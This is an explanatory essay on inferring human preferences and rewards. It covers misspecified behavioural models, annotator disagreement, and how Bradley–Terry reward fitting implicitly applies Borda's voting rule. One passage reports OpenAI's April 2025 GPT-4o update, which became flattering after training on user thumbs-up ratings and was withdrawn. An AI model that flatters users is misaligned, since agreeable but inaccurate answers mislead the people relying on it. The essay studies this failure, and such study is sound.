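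Suppose an observer assumes that a person is Boltzmann-rational. If the person takes every action at least occasionally, the observer will find the right best policies exactly when the person takes the best actions most often in every state, whatever pattern the person's errors follow. To rank all policies correctly, the observer needs the person to really be Boltzmann-rational, but can have the wrong β, since that only rescales the rewards. Similarly, an observer who correctly assumes that the person values variety can have the wrong weight on variety and still rank all policies correctly. An observer who assumes perfect rationality has no such margin for error.

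A walker who gives in to the doughnut shop on most days fails even the weaker condition, because their most frequent choice there is not their best one. A bias that changes the most common choice is therefore more harmful than random lapses.

An error in the discount factor can be serious even when it is tiny. Recall the person who gets a reward of 1 for staying at a café and 0 for everything else. Suppose their discount factor is 0.90 and the observer assumes 0.91. The true rewards make walking to the café and staying there best under either value. But the observer's assumption also allows any potential shaping calculated with 0.91, including one with a potential of −1,000 at the café and 0 at home. With the person's real discount factor, the shaping no longer cancels, because

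0.91Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.90Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.01Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is harmless, but the last term subtracts 10 for every step that ends at the café. An assistant that used these rewards with the correct discount factor would keep the person at home.

A wrong belief about the environment causes similar errors. Suppose a bus is thought to reach the café half the time and break down otherwise. A reward of 1,000 for arriving and −1,000 for breaking down would then average zero, so it would not affect the choice to take the bus. If the true chance of arriving is 51 per cent, the same rewards average 20, which favours taking the bus.

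Skalse and Abate prove that these problems affect every standard behavioural model. They measure the difference between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. If the discount factor or the transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, no standard model can guarantee a difference below 0.5. For the discount factor, the only exception is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next. New behavioural models are likely to have the same weakness, because the proof relies only on the ambiguities that standard models share.

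These are worst-case results. The misleading café rewards reach about 1,000 to explain a simple preference for one place, and a method that favours small rewards would avoid them. Skalse and Abate also prove that no model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward is safe against arbitrarily small errors in the observed policy. But they note that their proof shows this failure only when the person has almost no preference. If someone chooses soup 50.1 per cent of the time, an error of 0.2 percentage points reverses the inferred preference, but the mistake would matter little to that person.

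Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They showed that small, deliberately constructed biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but that under certain conditions the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of human behaviour. Skalse and Abate object that these conditions include a unique best-fitting reward function, which most real cases lack, and a technical requirement that may not usually hold. They also reject the ordinary distance between reward functions that Hong and colleagues use, because functions that are close by that measure can lead to very different behaviour.

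### Known biases and learned ones

A bias can make a person's preferences easier to infer if researchers model it correctly. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight kinds of departure from rationality, including noise, optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control. They used 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions, and gave each person one of 64 possible reward functions. An observer who knew the person's exact bias watched up to 30 actions and calculated how likely each reward function was.

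For every departure from rationality except the one based on loss aversion, some strength of the bias let the observer identify the reward better than perfect rationality did. Strong optimism worked best. Driving illustrates how a bias can reveal preferences. A far-sighted driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they care about speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if they care about speed and stays in lane if they don't, so only the short-sighted driver's behaviour shows which they prefer.

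This comparison favours the biases, because Chan and colleagues chose the most informative strength of each bias and gave the observer the correct model. Many other strengths made inference worse. When the observer instead treated a biased person as rational with random noise, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial probabilities. An observer that knew the kind of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Chan and colleagues used simulations because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the answer.

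In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah's team learned the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps and found significant practical difficulties.

More recent work considers people whose errors shrink with experience. Someone in their first week at a new canteen, for example, may order dishes they turn out to dislike, so an observer who treats those orders like later ones will misread their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone learn to act well in an unfamiliar environment. In one version, the learner has no regret in the long run, meaning that their average shortfall from the best policy tends to zero. In the other,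 their behaviour approaches that of a Boltzmann-rational person. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove guarantees for some inference methods in these settings and show that other guarantees are impossible. But the results still assume that the person eventually learns to act well, so they don't cover the walker who never stops giving in at the doughnut shop each week.

### Good predictions and wrong values

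Choosing the behavioural model that predicts best can lead to the wrong values, as Steinhardt and Evans show. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that assumes the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A system that accounts for the goal could predict them all, but a few small errors about how the work leads to the goal would make it less accurate than the system with the wrong values.

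Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a system with a correct understanding would also predict finer details, such as which parts of the work the person does carefully. They accept this as reasonable but give a precedent against relying on it. For years, language models built on grammatical structure did worse than models that predicted each word from the few words before it, even though linguists had good reason to think that sentences have such structure.

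In another simulation, a person had nine days to finish a tedious paper and started on the last possible day. A rational person would do it at once or not at all. After six days without work, a model that allowed only for random noise in the person's choices gave a very high probability that the person did not care about the paper. When the person finished it, the model attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returned almost to its initial value. A model that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never gave a high probability that the person did not care.

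The data available to companies make such mistakes more likely. Many online services have short records of a large number of people, and these records seldom show a long plan from start to finish. Even a long record may omit the goal. As Steinhardt and Evans point out, a service may record a student reading course notes every evening but not passing the exam or getting an internship because of it.

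### Clicks and ratings

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan apply a similar argument to online platforms in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). They model a user as having an impulsive side and a reflective side with different preferences. A platform that measures only how long people stay cannot determine whether they are enjoying themselves or struggling to stop. Suppose a user would like to stop after one video, but after each video has a 0.9 probability of impulsively watching another. They will watch ten videos on average. A change that raises the probability to 0.95 doubles the average to 20, although the user wanted none of the extra videos.

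Ratings can also mislead, although they seem better than clicks because they ask people for a judgement. Lang and colleagues point out that ChatGPT users could rate an answer without seeing the web pages it was based on, and that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to use this feedback for training. A user who can't check an answer may reward it for sounding confident or for agreeing with them.

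In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more flattering, and withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and noted that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Small-scale user trials had looked positive, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Because the update combined several changes, OpenAI's account does not show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

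## What noisy comparisons reveal about one person and about a population

Developers often pool comparisons from many annotators before fitting a reward model. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators choose the longer of two answers and 40 per cent choose the shorter. Everyone may be unsure and lean slightly towards the longer answer, or there may be two camps that are each certain. It could also be that most annotators saw no difference and picked one only because the form required a choice. A developer might collect more labels in the first case, offer people different styles in the second, and drop the question in the third, but can't determine which case applies from the split alone.

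### One person's scores and noise

A similar problem arises with a single annotator. Mei judges the same two answers many times and chooses the longer one 73 per cent of the time. Under the Boltzmann formula, β(r₁ − r₂) is then about 1, where r₁ and r₂ are her scores for the longer and the shorter answer. Her scores could differ by 1 with β = 1, or by 2 with β = 0.5, which means twice as much noise. Asking her about more answers doesn't help, because doubling all the scores and halving β leaves every choice probability the same, as in the café example.

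Yes-or-no ratings leave the same ambiguity. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) treats a rating as a comparison between an item's value and a threshold in the evaluator's mind, and allows ratings and comparisons to differ in accuracy. Multiplying every value and the threshold by some number, and dividing both accuracies by it, does not change the probability of any outcome. Researchers who use this model therefore have to fix one accuracy by convention before they can calibrate the rest.

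If Mei never erred, her choices would show only her ranking, and even that can be hard to learn when there are infinitely many options. In *Preference Identification*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) describe a person who prefers larger numbers and chooses between fractions strictly between 0 and 1. After any finite number of questions, some continuous preference fits every answer and still ranks 0 above 1. The problem goes away if we assume that people prefer more of something objectively better, such as money, but long and short answers have no such order.

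When several annotators judge the same answers, researchers can sometimes compare their reliability. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each annotator their own reliability, β, but assume that all annotators share one score, r, for each answer. If Mei chooses the longer answer 73 per cent of the time and Tom chooses it 88 per cent of the time, β(r₁ − r₂) is 1 for her and 2 for him, so Tom's β is twice Mei's. The unit of the scores is still arbitrary. Their sign is also arbitrary if the model allows a negative β for annotators who tend to pick the worse answer, because reversing the sign of every score and every β leaves the choices unchanged, just as Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner and reward produce the original policy.

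Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let reliability depend on an annotator's background. Their model is meant for data such as the PRISM dataset, whose 1,500 participants come from 75 countries and differ in education, religion and employment. To separate reliability from reward, they assume that part of the reliability function is known and not zero everywhere. For example, reliability might be 1 + γ × years of experience, with γ unknown. An annotator with no experience then has a reliability of 1, which fixes the unit and sign of the scores. If reliability were only γ × years of experience, the choices would depend on γ multiplied by the score gap, and no amount of data could separate γ from the gap.

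This assumption can be false, like the normalisations in inverse reinforcement learning, and so can the assumption that annotators share the same scores. Mei may be as careful as Tom but care half as much about length, and a model that classes her as unreliable will give her labels less weight. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does not claim that its fitted scale measures annotation noise, because disagreement can also come from legitimate differences in preference.

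### What lies behind a 60–40 split

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) studies what different kinds of feedback reveal about disagreement, without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. Each annotator has a stable type, which might be a set of values or a way of reading the task. On any occasion, the annotator may prefer answer 1 (+1), prefer answer 2 (−1) or have no strict preference (0). Let m be the average of one annotator's responses if they faced the same question many times.

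The aggregate direction μ is the average of m over all annotators. The persistent disagreement τ is the variance of m between annotators, so it excludes the wavering of each individual. The non-binary share α is the proportion of responses that are 0. When the form forces a choice, the model assumes that an annotator without a preference tosses a fair coin. The share choosing answer 1 is then (1 + μ)/2, so a 60–40 split means that μ = 0.2. It restricts the other two quantities only through the inequalities

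α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

With μ = 0.2, at least 20 per cent of responses must express a real preference to produce the lead, so α can be at most 0.8. τ is limited because someone who often has no preference can't have an m close to 1 or −1. Here, τ can be anything from 0 to 0.96 − α. Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination of α and τ within these limits is possible and produces exactly the same forced choices. The table shows four of these combinations.

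| Explanation of the split | τ | α | Two annotators disagree | One annotator, asked twice, changes answer | Abstentions, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses answer 1 with a 60% chance | 0 | 0 | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| Two camps, each certain | 0.96 | 0 | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% are always indifferent, 20% are certain of answer 1 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 48% | 40% | 80% |
| Everyone is indifferent on 80% of occasions and otherwise prefers answer 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 48% | 48% | 80% |

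Two randomly chosen annotators disagree with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 48 per cent, in every row. Asking the same annotator twice separates the rows with different values of τ. Count each forced choice as +1 or −1 and multiply the annotator's two answers. If the answers are independent apart from the annotator's type, the product averages m² for that person. Averaging over annotators and subtracting μ² gives the variance of m, which is τ. Since the product is +1 when the answers match and −1 when they differ, the disagreement rates are

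between annotators: (1 − μ²)/2

within one annotator: (1 − μ² − τ)/2

The gap between the two rates is τ/2. With two certain camps, it is 48 percentage points.

An abstain option identifies α directly, because α is the share of annotators who abstain. But it can't distinguish a population where everyone is uncertain from one split into two certain camps, since nobody abstains in either case. Repeated questions can't distinguish a population where everyone is uncertain from one where everyone is usually indifferent. A developer needs both abstentions and repeated answers to determine μ, τ and α.

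The results depend on how people behave when they answer. If indifferent annotators favour the longer answer instead of choosing at random, a 60–40 split can arise even when nobody has a preference. Saravanan and colleagues note that an unknown bias of this kind makes forced choices even less informative. When a question is repeated, an annotator who remembers their first answer may give it again to seem consistent, which makes a passing whim look like a stable preference. Even a correct τ doesn't show that annotators hold different values, because they may just interpret the instructions differently.

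Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data generated from their own model. They simulated three groups of questions, which called for more labels, personalisation or further inquiry, and gave all three the same forced-choice shares. A rule that used 512 anonymous choices per question did little better than chance. The rule reliably recovered the right response when it also used up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with an abstain option, but not when it used only one of these additions. These tests confirm the algebra but can't show whether people's repeated answers are independent in the way the model requires.

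### What pooled comparisons determine

Forced choices reveal what share of annotators prefer one answer to another. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call these shares, for every prompt and every pair compared, the conditional preference distribution. This distribution exists whether or not anyone has hidden scores. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model adds the assumption that a single score for each answer can reproduce all the shares.

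Under that assumption, the shares who prefer A to B and B to C determine the share who prefer A to C. If 60 per cent prefer A to B, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If 60 per cent also prefer B to C, the model multiplies the odds and predicts that A beats C by 2.25 to 1, or 69 per cent. If the real figure for A over C is 50 per cent, and annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores predict about 53 per cent for A over B, 53 for B over C and 57 for A over C, instead of the real 60, 60 and 50.

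Even unlimited data would not correct these predictions. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, as data grows, the fit approaches the closest set of shares the model can represent, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compare it. Changing the mix of comparisons can therefore change the scores even if nobody's preferences change. When people disagree, pooling their comparisons this way also amounts to applying a particular voting rule.

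A poor fit to the Bradley–Terry model can be a sign that annotators differ. Suppose half of them follow the model and prefer A to B and B to C 90 per cent of the time, so they prefer A to C 99 per cent of the time. The other half choose at random. In the pooled data, A is preferred to B 70 per cent of the time, B to C 70 per cent, and A to C 74 per cent. A single Bradley–Terry model that matched the first two figures would predict 84 per cent for the third. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that one Bradley–Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of such models.

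The Bradley–Terry model can fit pooled choices well even when annotators disagree. Suppose every annotator is perfectly consistent and values each answer at a common score plus a fixed personal taste. If these tastes are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, which Rust used for private components of reward, the pooled choices match the model exactly, and one uncertain person could produce the same data.

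The model also fits when winners and losers come from two independent sources. Developers can arrange this by pairing outputs from a good text generator with outputs from a bad one and labelling the good generator's output as the winner. Pukdee and colleagues show that an answer's fitted score is then the logarithm of a ratio, the probability that the good generator produces the answer divided by the probability that the bad one does. These scores reflect human preferences only to the extent that the choice of generators did.

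### Recovering the mix of types

To offer different styles to different people, a developer needs to know which types exist and how common each one is. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies of this, one by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis and one by Ge and colleagues. Both show that one comparison per annotator cannot distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the whole distribution of types.

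The two comparisons can involve different pairs. Suppose two prompts each have a long and a short answer, and half the annotators choose the long one each time. If each annotator sees only one prompt, nobody can tell whether the same people would prefer the long answer on both. If each sees both prompts, annotators with a stable preference for long or short answers will always choose the same length twice, while annotators choosing at random will do so half the time.

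Chidambaram and colleagues also argue for ternary preferences, which compare three responses instead of two. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), their reason is that when subpopulations have systematically different preferences, binary labels can mix their signals in ways that nobody can separate without further structure. Saravanan and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary, because repeated questions show whether a stable difference exists and richer rankings can then show what it consists of.

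Without structural conditions, even asking people the same question more than once may not reveal the mix of types in a population. Suppose that in one population, 80 per cent of people choose answer 1 with probability 0.6 and the other 20 per cent with probability 0.1. In another, 80 per cent choose it with probability 0.4 and 20 per cent with probability 0.9. Both populations choose each answer half the time, and 42 per cent of people in each change their answer when asked twice. But if everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model, the average gap between the two answers' scores favours answer 2 in the first population and answer 1 in the second.

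Asking a third time would distinguish these two populations, because 17 per cent of the first would choose answer 1 on all three occasions, compared with 20 per cent of the second. But *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) proves that, for any fixed number of repeats, two populations can give identical patterns of answers even though their average scores rank the options in opposite orders.

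Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to correct direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model. They estimate how often the same person would choose answer 1 both times if asked twice, then subtract the square of the overall share choosing it. In the 60–40 case, this gives 0.36 − 0.36 = 0 if everyone is equally unsure and 0.60 − 0.36 = 0.24 if there are two certain camps. They convert the difference into an approximate variance, across types of people, of the score gap between the two answers. They train a model to predict a person's two answers jointly, so the training data can pair comparisons from different prompts. Nobody has to answer the same question twice, but the model has to generalise correctly to repeated questions it hasn't seen.

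Shirali and colleagues can recover the average score gap exactly if every type labels every pair and each type follows the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose one type prefers the longer answer by 3 to 1 and another prefers the shorter by 2 to 1. They agree on the longer answer with probability 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 and on the shorter with probability 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6, so the longer answer wins the unanimous cases by 3 to 2. These odds are the product of the two types' odds, 3 and 1/2, so their logarithm is the sum of the two score gaps, or twice their average.

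Shirali and colleagues tested this with three simulated types, who wanted long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on unanimous labels agreed with the average score in 93.9 per cent of test cases, compared with 89.6 per cent for one trained on anonymous labels from random types. However, the method discards every disagreement. They prove that, with more than three types, any training objective of the direct kind they study must also discard every disagreement to find the right policy.

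Asking annotators to choose the best of three answers provides information that pairwise comparisons don't, even without tracking which choices came from the same person. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, assume that people's values for a set of answers follow a joint normal distribution, so liking one answer may be correlated with liking another. Suppose two long answers and one short answer have the same average value. Every pair splits 50–50, whatever the correlations. If people who like one long answer almost always like the other about equally, roughly half of them will choose the short one when they see all three. If the three values are unrelated and equally variable, each answer will get a third of the choices.

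Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that pairwise choices are consistent with infinitely many correlation patterns, while best-of-three choices determine all the averages and correlations, except for the zero point and scale. But the correlations may not come from differences between people. If each annotator sometimes preferred long answers and sometimes short ones, depending on mood, the same pattern would appear in data with one choice per annotator. The developer would need to observe the same people repeatedly to tell whether they have different stable preferences or moods that change.

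### Disagreement among real annotators

In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Michael Zhang and colleagues studied why annotators disagree. They drew up a list of causes from 100 randomly chosen disagreements in each of two preference datasets. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new cases from each dataset to check whether they agreed on the causes.

Length was one common cause of disagreement. Earlier work had found that annotators favour longer answers on average, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often want different amounts of detail. Annotators also disagreed about how to organise an answer, and about requests where the choice depends on personal taste. They disagreed about refusals too, even when both answers declined the request and differed only in how they did so.

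Given these causes, it is implausible that all the disagreement is careless error, but we can't determine τ or α from them. An annotator who prefers short answers today may still prefer them next month, or may just have been tired. Annotators might split over two refusals because they care about tone, or because they see no real difference and have to pick one. Sorting disagreements by apparent cause doesn't show how many would remain if the same annotators answered again or could abstain.

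Knowing annotators' backgrounds can set a lower limit on stable disagreement. Suppose the 60–40 split comes from two equally large groups, with 80 per cent of one and 40 per cent of the other choosing answer 1. The average m is 0.6 in the first group and −0.2 in the second, so the variance between the groups is 0.16. Stable disagreement must be at least that large, because differences within each group can only add to it. An annotator asked the same question twice would then change their answer at most 40 per cent of the time, instead of 48.

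Real surveys show differences of this kind. Shirali and colleagues analysed a Pew Research Center question that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. "Not at all likely" ranked first among Republicans but second among people with no party leaning. Random error that affected everyone alike would not produce different rankings in large groups.

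Such comparisons still leave a wide range for τ, from 0.16 to 0.96 in the example with two groups. Hiring more annotators to judge the same pair would measure the 60–40 split more precisely but would not narrow that range. If the dataset records who gave each label, researchers can look for people who consistently choose shorter answers across many prompts. The remaining disagreement could be noise or a stable taste that applies to only one prompt. The share of disagreement that is noise is therefore unknown in a dataset with one forced label per annotator on each pair.

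## Combining conflicting preferences into one ranking

If a developer knew exactly how every annotator ranked every answer, they would know what caused a 60–40 split, but they would still have to choose how a system should answer when the rankings conflict. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective ranking or choice. Social choice theory is the study of these rules.

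### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Letting the majority decide each pair of answers is a natural rule, but it can fail to produce a consistent ranking even when every annotator has one. For example, annotators might fall into three equal groups. The first ranks answer A over B over C, the second B over C over A, and the third C over A over B. Two-thirds of the annotators then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century mathematician who described it.

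No set of scores can reproduce these shares. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows this with the same figures. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer preferred two-thirds of the time must score about 0.69 more than the other. A would have to score 0.69 more than B, B 0.69 more than C, and C 0.69 more than A, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

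In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. In its usual modern form, his theorem sets five conditions for rules that combine people's individual rankings into a collective one.

1. The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
2. The collective ranking is complete and transitive.
3. If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
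4. The collective order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B, and not on where they place other options. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
5. There is no dictator, meaning no one person whose preferences the collective ranking always follows.

With three or more options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting on each pair fails the second because it can produce cycles.

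The theorem does not show that every rule is equally bad, or that cycles are common. If preferences have some structure, the first condition is stricter than a developer needs. Suppose A, B and C are a short, a medium and a long answer, and everyone has an ideal length and likes answers less the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of annotators, majority voting then never produces a cycle, and the winner is the favourite of the annotator with the median ideal length. The cycle above depends on the third group, who violate this assumption by liking the long answer best and the medium one least.

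A rule can also use more than rankings, such as how strongly people prefer one answer to another, if those strengths can be compared between people. It can return a mixture of answers instead of a ranking. Or it can give up independence, as developers do, intentionally or not, when they fit one reward model to pooled comparisons.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Suppose 70 per cent of annotators rank A over B over C, and 30 per cent rank B over C over A. An answer's Borda score is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. A wins 70 per cent of comparisons against each of B and C, so its Borda score is 0.70. B wins 30 per cent of comparisons against A and all comparisons against C, for a score of 0.65. C wins 30 per cent against A and none against B, for a score of 0.15.

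If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 1.82 for A, 1.66 for B and 0 for C. These scores predict that 54 per cent of people prefer A to B, 86 per cent prefer A to C and 84 per cent prefer B to C. All three predictions are wrong, since the true shares are 70, 70 and 100 per cent. But the average of the predicted shares preferring A to B and A to C is (54 + 86)/2 = 70 per cent, which equals A's Borda score. The corresponding averages for B and C also equal their Borda scores.

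This happens with any preferences. In an ideal fit, each answer has its own free score and the supply of comparisons is unlimited. Fitting then adjusts the scores until no small change to any of them would improve the match with the data. For an answer y, Halpern and colleagues show that this point comes when

average of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))) = average of P(y over z)

where r is the fitted score, P is the true share of people who prefer y to z, and both averages run over alternatives z drawn as in the data. The left side is the average win rate that the model predicts for y, and the right side is its Borda score. If we count a comparison of an answer with itself as a tie, the left side is the same function of the score for every answer, and it rises as the score rises. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score, so the fit ranks answers by Borda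 score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry found it again in 1952, and Lester Ford in 1957. All of them assumed that one set of scores had generated the win rates. Lowell Anderson and three co-authors stated the result in roughly its present form in 2009. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell restated it for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2024).

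Siththaranjan and his co-authors use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data, such as who the annotator is or what they were trying to achieve. If all annotators had the same scores, the Borda order would match those scores and nobody would notice the voting rule. When annotators differ and the data don't record how, the data show only pooled win rates. Someone who cares enormously about an answer will choose it almost every time, but someone who cares moderately may choose it nearly as often, so win rates can hide how strongly people care. The fit therefore ranks answers by how often they win, not by the average of people's scores.

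Shirali and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation follows the same order. Later training can magnify small differences in score. In the standard formula, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β·r) and rescales the results. Here r is the answer's score and β sets how hard developers push for high scores. At β = 10, a score gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds between two answers by about 20.

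### Near-copies

If a fourth answer almost identical to C is added, the annotators place it beside C in their rankings and split evenly on which of the two is better. A still wins 70 per cent of its comparisons with each other answer, so its Borda score stays at 0.70. B still wins 30 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, but it also wins all of those with the near-copy, so its score rises to 2.3/3, or 0.77. B now ranks above A, although no annotator has changed how they rank A, B and C.

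| Pair | True share preferring the first answer | Fitted share without the copy | Fitted share with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 54% | 43% |
| A over C | 70% | 86% | 83% |
| B over C | 100% | 84% | 87% |

This happens because Borda's rule gives a person's preference between two answers more weight the further apart they rank them. The 70 per cent put A one place above B, and the 30 per cent put B two places above A, with C in between. A leads because 0.7 × 1 is more than 0.3 × 2. With the copy, the smaller group puts B three places above A, so B leads because 0.3 × 3 is more than 0.7 × 1.

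Borda's rule breaks Arrow's independence condition here. If the 30 per cent ranked C and its copy below A, A would lead B by 0.90 to 0.77, even though every annotator would still order A and B the same way.

Copies are common in practice because a language model asked for several answers often gives the same one in different words. But even without copies, B overtakes A whenever C makes up more than 40 per cent of the answers developers draw for comparison. In an example by Shirali and colleagues with two equally large groups, raising the frequency of a third answer from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the order of the other two.

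Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang propose a weighted fit in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025). They represent answers as points in a space where similar answers lie close together. Each answer's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other answer, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. The fit also includes a small penalty on large scores. If C has a third of the space, it and its copy share that third, and A leads again.

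Procaccia and his co-authors prove that adding a copy then changes the other scores by an arbitrarily small amount, provided the copy is close enough to the original. The proof assumes that people's preferences change gradually from one point to the next. "Pay the bill" and "Don't pay the bill" have almost the same wording, so a measure based on wording would treat them as near-copies, although people may feel very differently about them. Halpern and colleagues note that developers no longer need to find duplicates but must instead specify what counts as close. Developers also have to choose the boundaries of the space. If those boundaries gave C's region more than 40 per cent of the space, B would lead in the weighted fit even without a copy.

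Developers can also change the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace the labels on each pair with the majority verdict before fitting, treating the minority's labels as noise. The fit then follows Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A wins all its contests with or without the copy, so it still ranks first. But the fit can no longer distinguish a 51 per cent majority from a unanimous one.

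*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) instead changes the formula that training minimises, so that it imitates Copeland's rule or another classical voting rule. For the Copeland version, the paper proves that the answer most people prefer gets the higher score when each pair of answers is fitted separately. When one set of scores has to fit many pairs, the formula gives a 90–10 majority 40 times the weight of a 51–49 majority, whereas Copeland's rule counts both as one win.

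### Whether broad acceptability is a merit

Borda's rule has defenders, and its apparent defect in the example may be partly a strength. B is the first or second choice of every annotator, while A is the last choice of 30 per cent. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring widely acceptable answers over answers that a narrower majority supports and others strongly dislike. That is a reasonable aim for a system that gives everyone the same answer on a divisive subject.

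The economist Eric Maskin makes a more general case in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2025), arguing that Arrow's independence condition is too strict because it stops a rule from using any evidence of how strongly people feel. His weaker condition lets the collective order of A and B also depend on how many options each person places between them. He shows that only Borda's rule meets this condition together with Arrow's other requirements and a few standard ones. The near-copy shows the weakness of this evidence. It reflects how strongly people feel only if the list of options is a fair sample, and in RLHF that list is whatever a language model happened to produce.

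Critics also object that Borda's rule rewards blandness. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally large groups who score summaries. The first gives a long summary 4, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. The second swaps the scores for long and short. The third gives the medium one 1 and the others 0. The medium summary wins 50.3 per cent of comparisons with each of the others, so it comes first under Borda's rule, although two of the groups much prefer something else. In the electric-car survey that Shirali and colleagues analysed, the winner under Borda's rule was only the second or third choice of each political group. A modest change in how often they drew each answer for comparison changed the winner.

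A compromise is easier to defend when people have to share the result, as they do with a city's speed limit. But two people who ask for summaries can get summaries of different lengths.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

If each answer's score can be set independently, the fit always respects unanimity. An answer that everyone prefers to another wins at least as often against every alternative, so its Borda score is higher. Real reward models instead calculate each score from features of the answer using a limited number of parameters, so correcting one answer's score also changes others.

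In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Luise Ge and colleagues prove that such a model, when its reward is a weighted sum of features, can rank two answers in the opposite order to everyone in the population, even after perfect training. Suppose the features are length and politeness, and three answers score (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1) on them. Sixty per cent of annotators prefer answers with a higher total of length and politeness. The others want answers to be as short as possible and don't care about politeness.

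The groups disagree on every pair, so the longer answer always wins by 60 to 40. Since all the splits are the same, the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced. The model can produce these scores by giving 0.27 points for each unit of length and nothing for politeness. Each answer then gets a near-copy. The copy of the shortest answer is slightly shorter than the original, and it gains twice as much politeness as it loses in length. Both groups prefer this copy, the first because the gain in politeness outweighs the loss in length, and the second because it is shorter. But the model gives it a lower score than the original because it is shorter. If the differences between originals and copies are small enough, comparing them has almost no effect on the fit, which depends on the larger differences that the groups disagree about.

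A more flexible model does not necessarily solve this. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that the failure can still occur when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. For degree 10, their counterexample needs 112 answers but only three annotators. They prove the same for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded parameters, and conjecture that it holds for larger networks, including transformers. These are constructed cases, so they don't show how often a trained reward model reverses a unanimous preference.

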